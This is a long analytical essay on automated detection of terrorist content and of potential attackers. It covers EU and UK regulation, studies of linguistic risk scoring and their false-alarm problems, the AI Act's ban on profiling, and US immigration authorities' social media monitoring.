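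Speed also matters for ordinary propaganda. The Home Office cited research finding that a third of all links to Islamic State propaganda were shared within an hour of its release, and most within two hours. A company that takes a day to review a video carefully may therefore remove it after most of its audience has seen it. The group's supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, many of them too small to build their own classifiers.

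### Removed evidence of war crimes

Rapid removal can also destroy evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over killings shown in videos, several of which had appeared on social media. The same year, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and Syrian groups reported losing recordings of the war and sometimes entire channels.

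In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of social media content that its own reports had cited as evidence of abuses, and found that 619, or 11%, were no longer available. The Syrian Archive, which preserves recordings of the Syrian war, told Human Rights Watch that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had collected, or more than 350,000, were no longer on the site.

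These are counts of missing content, not of false alarms by a classifier or hash database. Some people delete their own videos because they fear reprisals, and platforms remove content for copyright violations or graphic violence. The numbers could also understate the loss, because both organisations could check only material they already knew about. If software blocked a video during upload, investigators could not save a copy or record that it existed.

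Some of the removals may have been correct. A video in which a fighter boasts about murdering prisoners is both propaganda and evidence against him. A more accurate classifier would detect it more reliably, and other platforms could then use a shared hash to remove copies that witnesses had posted there. The solution is to hide the video from the public but keep it so that investigators can request it. Human Rights Watch called for an independent system to preserve such material. The companies or an archive would then hold a great deal of distressing and personal footage, and somebody would have to decide who gets access. This also wouldn't help journalists and victims' families who need the video to stay public.

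### The European Union's one-hour rule

Since June 2022, an authority in any EU country has been able to order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour. The rule covers platforms of all sizes, and those that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. The regulation exempts material published for journalism, education, art, research or countering terrorism. It requires platforms to keep removed content for six months for appeals and terrorism investigations. That may save some evidence, but war crimes investigations often begin much later and are not among the regulation's stated reasons for keeping content.

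The hour begins when the platform receives the order, not when somebody uploads the video. An authority must first find the content, assess it and write the order, so the rule would have done little to stop the first copies of the Christchurch video. It is more useful against propaganda that would otherwise stay online for weeks on a site with few moderators.

The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports on the European Commission's evaluation, published in late November 2026. Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. As of April 2025, platforms had taken down the content after 92% of orders. This figure measures only whether platforms complied, so removing a journalist's video after a wrongful order would count as a success.

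Over the same period, authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 for every order. In a referral, the authority asks the platform to consider removing content voluntarily under the platform's own rules. Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 the year before. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) explains that orders fell because platforms had increasingly removed the content after a referral. Referrals are quicker and less coercive, but they lack the legal safeguards of an order. Authorities must give reasons for an order, and both the platform and the person who posted the content can challenge it in court.

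The regulation also affects posts that no authority has seen. If a platform receives at least two final removal orders within a year, a regulator can declare it "exposed" to terrorist content, and the platform must then take its own measures against that content. Irish police issued their first order only in 2025, but Ireland's media regulator made four such findings in 2024 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Under the regulation, authorities can't force these platforms to use automated tools, but a company with millions of uploads has few other options. It also risks much more by missing terrorist content than by removing a lawful post, so by the cost rule in the first section, it has good reason to set a low threshold.

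*Regulating online terrorist content*, published in January 2026 by the EU's own Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), raises this concern. Based on research and interviews with experts, it warns that platforms may remove too much. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Tools like the Home Office classifier could contribute to both problems, because software trained only on Islamic State videos can misclassify Arabic recordings and cannot detect neo-Nazi videos.

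A Dutch evaluation by the consultancy Ecorys (2026) was more favourable. It found no evidence that the Dutch law implementing the regulation had led to systematic violations of fundamental rights or excessive removal of lawful content. The two findings are compatible if Dutch authorities choose their orders carefully while platforms remove too much on their own. The lack of evidence of mistakes is only moderately reassuring, because FRA found that users face practical obstacles to challenging removals and have little incentive to try.

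Ecorys also found it hard to measure whether the regulation had reduced the total amount of terrorist content online, as opposed to removing the items that authorities identified. The European Commission said in February 2026 that it would consider revising the regulation after its evaluation. Before expanding it, the Commission should have independent reviewers check a random sample of orders and referrals. This would show how often authorities were right to want the content removed, which the 92% figure doesn't measure.

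### Proactive detection in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorism content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends ways to do so in its codes of practice. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) included a proposal to stop terrorism content "at source". Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain platforms use hash matching to detect terrorism content.

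The measure is not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and if it doesn't, the changes will take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Murray, the minister responsible for online safety, welcomed the changes as a way to help platforms seek out illegal material. Ofcom had already finished work in June on a separate measure to prepare platforms for a surge of illegal content during events such as a terrorist attack (Ofcom, *Crisis response protocol*, 2026).

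Ofcom already recommended hash matching for images of child sexual abuse, where it is simpler to apply because such images are illegal almost regardless of who shares them or why. Under British law, sharing terrorist material is usually a crime only if the person intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. The same video can therefore be illegal in one post and lawful in another, and hash matching can't distinguish the two because a hash contains no information about intent. Platforms can reduce this problem by reviewing matches and exempting established news organisations, but that exemption wouldn't protect a witness with a new account.

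Civil liberties groups object more broadly to checking content before publication. In 2022, while Parliament was still debating the law, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that the law's duty to prevent people from encountering illegal content amounted to prior restraint, or censorship before anyone has seen the material. Courts generally treat prior restraint as more serious than punishment afterwards because the public never learns what it missed. The counterargument is that removing an attacker's livestream after publication is too late. That is a good reason to block near-exact copies of a confirmed attack video during upload, but a much weaker reason to block everything in a database whose largest category is glorification.

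The law also gives Ofcom a stronger power, the technology notice, which could require a particular platform to use accredited detection software. A notice can cover only public content for terrorism, but it can also cover private messages for child sexual abuse. Ofcom gave the government its final advice in May 2026, but ministers still have to approve minimum standards of accuracy, and someone must then test products against them. Standards that relied on tests with random uploads would repeat the weakness of the Home Office test. The standards should also require separate error rates for news footage, witness recordings and videos in Arabic, where false alarms are likely to be most common.

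Ofcom's original proposals also included automated tools to find fraud and illegal suicide content. In November, the only previously unknown material it recommended using software to detect was images of child sexual abuse. It said it would consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology for more kinds of harm. If these include terrorism, platforms would have to go from recognising known files to classifying new ones.

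## Trying to identify future attackers from what they write

Matching a file against a database can show that someone has uploaded known propaganda, but not whether that person is planning an attack. Researchers have therefore tried to score people instead of files, usually by combining everything a person has posted on a forum or social network. Much of this work followed the attacks of 22 July 2011, when Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. Police can't find a lone attacker by infiltrating a group or tapping calls between accomplices. *Detecting Linguistic Markers for Radical Violence in Social Media* (Cohen, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) proposed searching extremist forums for "weak signals" that such an attacker might leave.

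### Warning signs in writing

Psychologists who assess threats use a list of eight "warning behaviours" that often precede a targeted attack. *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik* (Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann, 2015) identifies six of them in Breivik's case. Some of the eight, such as preparing weapons, happen mostly offline. Cohen and colleagues chose the three that seemed easiest to detect in posts.

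Leakage means telling others about an intention to harm a target. Fixation means being so preoccupied with a person or cause that one's own work and relationships suffer. Identification means seeing oneself as a warrior for a cause, or taking an earlier attacker as a role model. A simple program could look for leakage by searching for "I'm going to" near a violent verb, for fixation by counting how often one name recurs, and for identification by searching for military terms and the names of attackers.

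Attackers often show these signs. Kupper and Meloy studied 30 manifestos by people who had carried out or planned attacks, and all three signs were among the most frequent warning behaviours. Psychiatric News reports that leakage occurs in 60% to 90% of cases of targeted violence. But police who find a threat cannot estimate from this figure alone how likely the person who made it is to attack. Most leakage is not followed by an attack, though Meloy believes police should investigate every instance.

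Shrestha, Akrami and Kaati (2020), in *Introducing Digital-7*, tested a longer list of signs on texts by real attackers. They made word lists for anger, grievance, leakage, military terms, earlier attackers' names, and "othering" (dividing the world into "us" and "them"). They also estimated a seventh variable, a set of personality traits that includes narcissism and psychopathy. For each word list, a person's score is the share of their words that appear on it. They compared texts by six attackers with writing by about 52,500 users of blogs and forums, some of them extremist. The attackers scored above average in 39 of 42 comparisons, and all the differences were statistically significant.

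This result is much weaker than it sounds, because with 52,500 people the average is so precise that almost any difference from it is statistically significant. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, counted as scoring high on leakage because 0.101% of his words were on the list, compared with an average of 0.095%. That difference is 0.03 standard deviations, and thousands of the other users very probably scored higher. Three of the six attackers were less than one standard deviation above the average for leakage. Shrestha and colleagues did not report how many ordinary users scored as high as the attackers, which an operator would need to know. They recommend that an analyst read the sentences behind every score.

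Most of the attackers' texts were also manifestos, written to explain an attack. A program that can distinguish a manifesto from a blog may have learned to recognise a type of document, and might do much worse on what the same person wrote six months earlier. Researchers have few alternatives. CREST's *Linguistic threat assessment* mentions a database of only about 25 manifestos by lone attackers. The Profile Risk Assessment Tool, described in the first section, relied on 11 politically or religiously motivated offenders. Pelzer and his colleagues found that only a few of the case files of 72 German jihadists convicted of terrorism-related crimes contained anything the offenders had written online.

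The Conversation's *Analyzing online posts could help spot future mass shooters and terrorists* describes preliminary research that makes a better comparison, between people who later became violent and angry commenters who did not. Those who became violent had used words such as "hate", "you" and "they" more often, and words such as "world" and "time" less often. These are group averages, and many harmless people also write "hate" and "they".

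### Ranking the members of a forum

A program can rank a forum's members by how extreme they seem, instead of looking for signs of an attack. Scrivens, Frank and Davies describe one such method, Sentiment-based Identification of Radical Authors (SIRA), in *Identifying Radical Text Online*. They tried it on about a million posts by 26,000 users of four Islamic forums.

SIRA uses sentiment analysis, in which software rates how positive or negative a text is. *Understanding the Collective Identity of the Radical Right Online* (Scrivens, 2017) applies the method to 141,763 posts on the Canadian section of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The software looked for 126 words referring to Jews, Black people and LGBTQ people and rated the language around each one. The original version of SIRA then gives each author a "radical score" out of 40.

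| Component | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of negative posts, and their share of the author's posts | 5 + 5 |
| Severity | Number of very negative posts, and their share of the author's posts | 5 + 5 |
| Duration | Time between the author's first and last negative posts | 10 |
| Average | Average sentiment of the author's posts | 10 |

Each measurement becomes a percentile. An author with more negative posts than 90% of members gets 4.5 out of 5 points for the number of negative posts. If the author's share of negative posts is at the 60th percentile, that adds 3 out of 5 points, for a volume score of 7.5 out of 10.

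Because the scores are percentiles, somebody will always come near the top, even on a forum where nobody is dangerous. The scores also count negative language near keywords, so on a forum about Islam, a member who spent years furiously condemning Islamic State could score high if the group's name was a keyword. Scrivens and colleagues say that SIRA seems useful for finding users who may interest counter-extremism agencies, but that it can't detect or predict the sentiment that will lead to an act of terror. They propose recalculating the scores every month to look for sudden changes.

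### Adopting Islamic State's vocabulary

*Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users* (Rowe and Saif, 2016) examined change over time. The researchers collected the European followers of 512 Twitter accounts that an earlier study had identified as supporting Islamic State. The resulting dataset covered about 154,000 users and, according to Lancaster University (2016), more than 104 million tweets.

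Rowe and Saif looked for two signs of support: using terms from a list of pro-Islamic State vocabulary, and sharing material from pro-Islamic State accounts. Only 727 users, about one in 200, showed such signs. The researchers compared each user's tweets from before and after the signs first appeared. Fernandez and Alani explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism* that these users had begun to communicate with many new people and adopt many new words before the signs appeared. They were also more likely to pick up pro-Islamic State terms from users who had similar connections and shared similar material.

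The sequence suggests that a change in someone's contacts might give some warning of a change in their language. *Detecting Psychological Change through Mobilizing Interactions and Changes in Extremist Linguistic Style* also found that, over time, Twitter users' vocabulary and style moved closer to those of tweets supporting violent extremism, and that this shift was associated with interactions encouraging action. Comparing people with their own past avoids one weakness of SIRA, because someone who has always been angry doesn't stand out.

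But people also acquire new contacts and words when they change jobs, convert to a religion or start following a war. Most of the 727 first showed the signs in the summer of 2014, when Islamic State was publishing videos of beheadings and many people were talking about the group. The study measured whether people adopted the language, not whether they travelled to Syria or planned an attack.

### What the labels measure

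Sympathisers, journalists, researchers and opponents of a terrorist group all use its name and quote its slogans. Scrivens and colleagues describe a program designed to sort web pages into four classes: pro-extremist, anti-extremist, news about extremism, and pages that didn't discuss it. It classified 80% of the pages correctly. Fernandez and Alani describe research suggesting that differences in how supporters and others use the same words can help software tell them apart.

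Errors in the labels can also spread from one study to the next. In 2017 Saif trained a classifier to separate supporters of Islamic State from opponents. It did better than classifiers based on word counts or networks of contacts, but the 566 supporters in its data came from the earlier study with Rowe. If that group included a reporter who had quoted and shared propaganda, the new classifier would have been trained to label reporters as supporters, and the test would have treated that label as correct. Fernandez and Alani list poor verification of datasets among the field's main problems, and point out that a wrong label can put an innocent person under surveillance.

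Careful reading by people does not fully solve this. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) examines English, French and Arabic posts that a specialist contractor had labelled for how radical they were and how strongly they called for action. Two trained linguists relabelled the French posts and many of the English ones. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, was 0.26 for radicalism and 0.13 for calls to action in English, and 0.50 and 0.43 in French. The researchers had deliberately left room for subjective judgment. Stricter instructions would probably have raised these figures, but might also have hidden a real disagreement about what the posts meant.

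A model's score depends heavily on whose labels it is tested against. Riabi and colleagues tested a model trained on the contractor's French labels for calls to action. It scored about 66 out of 100 against other labels by the contractor, but only 50 to 53 against labels that combined several annotators' judgments. All these labels describe only the text, so neither result shows how well the model predicts what an author will do.

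### Violent and non-violent members of one forum

To learn what forum members had done offline, one group of researchers asked a former violent extremist, who had spent more than ten years in the North American far right, to go through about 7,000 usernames from Stormfront's Canadian section. He identified 49 people he knew to be violent and 50 he knew to be non-violent extremists. According to GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, the violent users wrote 12,617 posts and the non-violent ones 17,659. Posting less was the only characteristic the researchers tested that distinguished the violent group.

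In a second study, the researchers compared samples of posts by these two groups and by other members of the forum. GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022) gives the results.

| What the posts contained | Violent | Non-violent | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist ideology | 748 | 1,328 | 857 |
| Signs of mobilising for violence | 157 | 277 | 189 |
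| Terrorist symbols, slogans or prominent figures (part of the row above) | 61 | 21 | 26 |

A classifier that looked for ideology or calls to action would have ranked the wrong group first. SIRA might well have done the same, because it gives up to 10 points for years of negative posting and another 5 for the number of negative posts. The researchers suggest that violent members say less in public because they fear the police, and recommend that analysts pay more attention to people who post fewer extremist messages.

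That advice would be hard to follow, since nearly everyone posts few extremist messages. Symbols and slogans were about three times as common in the violent group's posts as in the non-violent group's, so they look more useful. But the forum had thousands of other members, so most people using the symbols would still not be among the known violent ones. The study also relied on one man's memory of 99 people, and it isn't clear whether the violence came before or after the posts. Some users may have stopped posting because they were in prison. Still, it is one of the few studies with any information about actual violence, and its results give reason to doubt that the most extreme writers are the most dangerous people.

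Attackers may also write less as they prepare. Kupper and Meloy's *Going dark* (2023), a pilot study of the men who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh, a supermarket in Buffalo and a bar in Bratislava, reports that they were less active online when they were more active on the ground. Three cases can't establish a rule, but software that flags people when they start posting more often could miss someone who follows this pattern.

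### GIFCT's search for attacks under way

GIFCT, which runs the shared hash database, attempted an easier task in a technical trial it published in 2023. It tried to find posts showing that an attack had just begun or was about to begin, ideally ones by the attacker or an accomplice, so that member companies could act before a manifesto or livestream spread.

GIFCT assumed that several weak signals together would be stronger than one. It compiled lists of words for extremist groups and slogans, for mass violence and for immediacy, such as "breaking" and "now". In practice all of these signals were keywords, though GIFCT called them behavioural as well as linguistic. Using them, GIFCT collected 82,440 public posts from Twitter, Instagram, Telegram, news sites, blogs and the dark web, mostly in March and April 2022. It then kept only the 1,078 posts that contained an extremist term, a violent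 term and a term for immediacy.

Most of these were still irrelevant. Of 511 news items with a white supremacist term, about 18% concerned white supremacist violence or threats, and most of those were about arrests or trials. AWD can stand for Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, but it usually meant all-wheel drive. One car review passed all three filters because it described a "stealth bomber appearance" near the words "breaking news". Among the 265 posts from other websites and apps, 7% were relevant. GIFCT found a few threats, but none were specific enough to be credible.

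GIFCT estimated how much it had missed by checking the data against its own record of attacks during the trial. Ten of the attacks involved Islamist extremists, and only four of those appeared in the data. GIFCT concluded that combining the lists had reduced false alarms but had not helped it find more real cases. The trial covered only public posts and used word lists mainly in English and Arabic, although it returned material in more than 54 languages. A platform with its own staff and account data could do better, but the trial gives no reason to expect keyword lists to identify an attacker in advance.

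### What newer language models can add

A current large language model would be very unlikely to confuse a car with a neo-Nazi group, but slang that extremists invent to mislead outsiders is harder to interpret. In 2025, De Kock and colleagues tested language models on the coded vocabulary of two extremist platforms and found that general-purpose models couldn't consistently detect or decode it. Further training on such text and specialised prompts improved the results considerably, so this weakness may not last.

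Telling real threats from idle ones is harder. *Prick Us, Do We not Bleed?* (Marcus, 2026), a conference talk based on more than 200,000 posts on X, describes extremist communities as so full of inflammatory language, idle threats and joking that simple methods produce a "sea of false-positives". Marcus looks for signs of leakage that may accompany escalation towards violence.

Models that process a whole conversation should be better at telling jokes from real threats. The surrounding messages helped with this in the Instagram study by Qadir and colleagues. A threat that friends treat as real, or that follows questions about a particular building, is more worrying than the same words among people trying to outdo each other in outrageousness. Chatbot companies have a lot of this context because users have long private conversations with their chatbots, as the person who later carried out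 the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did with OpenAI's.

Developers short of real examples can also ask a language model to write some. Riabi and colleagues had a model generate radical posts in the voices of invented people, to test how a detector treated different social groups. Their annotators agreed more about these posts than about the real English ones, with scores of 0.51 for radicalism and 0.40 for calls to action, though the agreement measures differed. Some of the generated posts relied heavily on stereotyped keywords. A detector tested mainly on such posts would probably look more accurate than it is.

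Even a model that interprets posts better can't learn what distinguishes attackers from other people who make threats unless somebody has collected a reasonable number of cases of both and found out what those people did. Research on members of the public who had made explicit threats is promising. Those who went on to commit violence showed preparation, a recent burst of activity related to the target, or a first act of violence unrelated to the planned one more often than those who did not. Much of this happens offline, so police and relatives may learn of it sooner than a platform.

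### Rare attackers and analysts' time

Even with good labels, attackers are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct alerts. In 2017 the researcher Timme Bisgaard Munk estimated the ratio at 100,000 false alarms for every real terrorist. A system that caught every terrorist and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would reach that ratio if one in every ten million people screened was a terrorist. Pelzer expects that automated monitoring for future attackers would create hundreds of investigations a day, which he considers unrealistic.

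The best defence of these tools is that analysts can't read everything. Scrivens (2020), in *Exploring Radical Right-Wing Posting Behaviours Online*, argues that searching by hand has become nearly impossible, so some software has to filter the material. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, five of whom will attack someone, and analysts have time to study 100 accounts. If they choose accounts at random, they will find 0.05 attackers on average. If a ranking puts two of the five in the top 100, the other 98 people are flagged wrongly, but analysts find 40 times as many attackers as they would by choosing at random.

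This argument supports using a ranking only to decide what analysts read next, and only if the ranking works. It fails if the ranking puts talkative non-violent extremists above quiet violent ones, because analysts would then do better to choose accounts at random. An agency can't tell whether its ranking works without data on who became violent. It could get some by having analysts examine a random sample of accounts alongside the top-ranked ones, without telling them which are which, though it might need years and many forums to find enough violent people.

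Pelzer would use such tools mainly to help police monitor extremists they already know about. This greatly raises the base rate, and the police can check what they read against other information. In group discussions held for a German research project, ordinary citizens readily accepted monitoring of known violent extremists but not mass surveillance. But monitoring known extremists can't find an attacker whom nobody has noticed.

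### Buffalo: detection or follow-up?

In June 2021, the 17-year-old who would attack a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 answered a school question about his future plans with "murder-suicide". The school told the police, who took him to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation. He said he had been joking and was released within days. He later bought a rifle legally.

Over the following months, he kept a diary of his preparations on a private server on the chat platform Discord. He wrote there that his answer at school had not been a joke. About half an hour before the attack, he invited others to read the diary. Psychiatric News reports that he told 15 people his plans in a private chatroom. None of them is known to have warned the police in time.

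A teacher's concern brought him to police attention almost a year before the attack, without a classifier. The follow-up relied on a short evaluation of a young man who had strong reason to lie. New York law already allowed judges to temporarily bar dangerous people from having guns, but nobody applied for such an order. After the attack, the governor ordered the state police to seek one whenever they had probable cause to think someone was a danger. Such an order suits an uncertain threat better than prolonged detention does, because someone wrongly judged dangerous temporarily loses access to guns rather than their freedom.

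The diary went undetected, although it was explicit enough that even a fairly simple classifier might have flagged it. To find it, Discord would have had to scan private writing that its author had shown to nobody. An alert in the last half hour before the attack would have left the police very little time.

Hindsight makes the school's warning look clearer than it was. Many teenagers write shocking things that they don't mean, as the arrest of the thirteen-year-old in Tennessee shows. The FBI more clearly failed to follow up on warnings before the 2018 attack at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The gunman had posted "I'm going to be a professional school shooter" under his own name, and a stranger reported it to the FBI, which closed the case without identifying him. A few weeks before the attack, someone who knew him phoned the FBI to warn that he had guns and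 might shoot up a school, but staff didn't pass this on to the local office. More alerts would have been of little use, because the FBI was mishandling the ones it already had.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act restricts how authorities may use scores like these. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person, or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including predicting their behaviour. The Act bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires authorities to judge people by what they have done.

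If police used only a SIRA score to rank forum members by how likely they were to commit an attack, they would very probably break this rule. Digital-7 raises the same problem, and one of its seven variables explicitly measures personality. The Act makes an exception for AI that supports a person's assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police could therefore use software to search a suspect's posts after finding that he had bought bomb-making chemicals for an attack. An explicit threat might also be enough, since making one can itself be a crime.

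The ban also doesn't apply to software that classifies posts without making predictions about their authors, so a platform can still use it to find terrorist propaganda or threats. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to tell the authorities if they have information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen.

Because of the word "solely", police may still use a tool that combines profiling with other evidence, such as past offences, though the Act treats it as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act doesn't specify how much other evidence is enough. If an officer only glanced at each score before approving it, the decision would in substance still rest on profiling, and courts should treat it that way.

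The largest gap is that the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. Police and intelligence agencies both work to prevent terrorism, so a method that is illegal for a police force may fall outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it. Other national and European laws still apply to intelligence services, but courts and oversight bodies can't easily examine a secret ranking, and people who don't know about their scores can't challenge them.

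## United States immigration authorities: from screening visa holders to tracking critics

The EU's AI Act bans predicting crimes from profiling alone, but in 2017 American officials wanted to do almost the same thing to visa applicants. They dropped the idea a year later because they couldn't find software that worked. But they kept reading foreigners' posts, and by 2025 they were looking for students who supported causes the government opposed and for Americans who criticised the immigration authorities.

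Two parts of the government do most of this work. The State Department issues and revokes visas. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), finds, detains and deports people who have no right to stay.

### Predicting who would become a terrorist

In January 2017, President Trump's first travel ban required agencies to assess whether a visa applicant was likely to become a "positively contributing member of society" and whether the applicant intended to commit crimes or acts of terrorism. ICE soon asked companies for software that could make these judgments automatically, partly from social media. It called the plan the Extreme Vetting Initiative and wanted at least 10,000 leads a year for its investigators.

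A quota of 10,000 leads guarantees false alarms. The United States issues roughly ten million temporary visas in a typical year. If ten recipients were planning an attack, even a system that ranked those ten first would have to flag 9,990 other people to fill the quota, and 99.9% of its leads would be wrong.

In November 2017, 54 computer scientists, mathematicians and other experts urged DHS to abandon the plan. They warned about false alarms, but their more basic objection was that nobody had defined or measured what it means to contribute to society. Developers would therefore need a proxy label. They might use income to measure contribution, or treat a Facebook post criticising American foreign policy as a sign of danger.

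In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that ICE had given up on the software because it had found no product that could do the job. It planned instead to pay about 180 contract workers to monitor some 10,000 foreign visitors it considered high-risk. ICE was sensible to abandon prediction, given how poorly researchers have done at identifying future attackers, but it continued the monitoring.

### A search engine for "derogatory" posts

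ICE already had a tool for this kind of monitoring, Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST). Its pilot began in September 2014, before Extreme Vetting, according to DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, a form that the department's privacy office approved in 2019.

An analyst uploads 30 to 50 facts about a person, such as their name, phone number and course of study. GOST searches public web pages, social media and commercial databases, and returns the person's accounts, photographs and addresses, along with a diagram of their family and associates. The analyst checks that the results concern the right person and selects the useful ones. Analysts can also set thresholds for alerts about new material. ICE used GOST mainly to locate people who had overstayed their visas, and also to check whether foreign students had switched to subjects with military applications.

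GOST learns how to rank later results from the analysts' selections. Like the labels for Facebook's suicide detection, these selections record people's judgments, not outcomes. If analysts often selected angry posts about American foreign policy, GOST would rank such posts higher, and analysts would see more of them.

In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that GOST ranked people from 1 to 100 by their relevance to the user's mission, and that ICE used it to find "derogatory" posts. According to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025), the posts were derogatory about the United States, and ICE looked for them under the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. Officials who vet people also use "derogatory information" to mean anything that counts against an applicant, including a criminal record, so the word alone doesn't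 prove that ICE penalised insults. But the term is so vague that each analyst can decide whether it covers a political opinion.

The DHS form states that the targets of these investigations were foreigners, though ICE might also collect information about associates who were citizens or permanent residents. By 2019, ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates staff misconduct and helps protect employees, was also using GOST to search the general public's posts for threats. OPR drew up a list of words that might imply violence towards ICE, added the names of threatened employees, and received daily reports of public posts containing these terms. Its staff passed a post to investigators only if they judged the threat credible.

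### Nobody measured whether the screening worked

DHS expanded social media screening without finding out how well it worked. In February 2017 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined its pilot programmes for screening people who applied for visas or other immigration benefits. The inspector general found that DHS had not set criteria for judging whether the pilots succeeded, so the results could not show whether a larger programme would be worthwhile.

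In a briefing for the incoming administration, the agency that handles immigration applications reported that, in its pilots with refugees, applicants' social media accounts had not yielded clear links to national security concerns, even for people whom other checks had identified as possible threats. This suggests that the screening missed many cases, though the other checks may have been wrong.

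The State Department began collecting social media usernames from nearly all visa applicants in 2019. In 2021 the White House office that reviews government forms rejected a DHS plan to collect them from many more travellers, because DHS had not shown that the information would be useful. In *Social Media Monitoring*, the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, observes that DHS officials often tell Congress how they use social media but rarely discuss whether it works.

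DHS could have measured fairly easily, for some purposes, whether checking social media improved its decisions. It could have had analysts assess a random sample of applicants with and without seeing their accounts, and counted how often the accounts correctly changed the decision. This wouldn't work for terrorism, because a sample would contain too few terrorists, but it could show how often analysts misread a joke or attributed a stranger's account to an applicant.

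### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The programme, called "Catch and Revoke", was meant to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the United States classifies as terrorist, so the department could cancel their visas.

Detecting support for Hamas is a different task from predicting an attack. Flagging a student who praises Hamas but would never hurt anyone is correct if the system looks for support, but a false alarm if it looks for future terrorists. Such opinions are also far more common than attacks, so a larger share of alerts can be correct. But software still has to distinguish support for Hamas from reporting on it, sympathy for Palestinian civilians and criticism of Israel, which all use much of the same vocabulary.

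The department announced no error rate. In August 2025 it said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, mostly for overstays and crimes, and 200 to 300 for support for terrorism. These figures don't show how many of those 200 to 300 people had actually supported a terrorist group, or how many cases began with software.

The best-known case involved Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls to divest from Israel. Masked agents arrested her in the street in March 2025, and ICE detained her for about six weeks until a judge ordered her release. An opinion article about divestment looks like a false alarm if officials were looking for support for terrorism, but it would be a correct alert if they were looking for critics of Israel.

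It's unclear whether AI had any part in her arrest. At a trial that summer, an ICE official testified that analysts had reviewed a list of about 5,000 names and written reports on 100 to 200 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of Israel and Jews. Officials may therefore have identified these people mainly through a list compiled by activists. As with Social Sentinel's tracking of protesters, more accurate detection would not have solved the main problem, that the government was punishing people for their opinions.

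### How ICE began counting criticism

Meanwhile, ICE was expanding the monitoring that protects its own staff. In February 2020 it sought a contractor to search the internet for threats to its leaders, employees and buildings. In *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020), ICE asked for real-time monitoring of "all social media activities", psychological profiles, and the locations of people who made threats. It also asked the contractor to rate posts as positive, neutral or negative and to report the total number of negative references to ICE, five years before the controversy over such counts.

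A draft for the next contract, which The Intercept reported on in February 2025, repeated nearly all of this. ICE also wanted a running total, by platform, of the posts the contractor supplied. Both documents required daily, weekly, monthly and annual reports "even when there is no reportable activity". The lists of statistics included threats by type and target, but not the share of reported threats that turned out to be real. A contractor could meet the reporting requirements without learning how many false alarms it had raised.

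In a June 2025 notice, *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), ICE invited small businesses to describe their ability to do the work. The attached work statement, which ICE had finished editing on 28 May, named nine platforms: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE also asked contractors to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

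The contractor's software searches for threats and raises alerts. Once the contractor identifies a threat, it reviews the author's earlier posts for signs of a "proclivity for violence", which in the February draft include empathy with a group that has violent tendencies. It then tries to identify the author. The draft calls for the person's legal name, address, Social Security number, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record or, if these are unavailable, clues such as a photograph or possible relatives. ICE also wanted facial recognition to help match one person's accounts on different platforms.

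The draft bars contractors from entering restricted sites, getting around technical restrictions or contacting the people they monitor. These limits seem hard to reconcile with some of ICE's requests, such as recovering deleted messages or finding out which websites somebody visited before making a threat.

Barbaricum, a Washington defence contractor, held the 2020 contract. Amivero, a small firm in Virginia, won the replacement contract on 22 September 2025. The table combines figures from the government contracts database HigherGov, OrangeSlices' *Amivero scores a pair of DHS wins* and YAC News.

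| | Barbaricum, 2020–2025 | Amivero, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $6.0 million | $8.2 million |
| Length | 5.5 years | 3 years |
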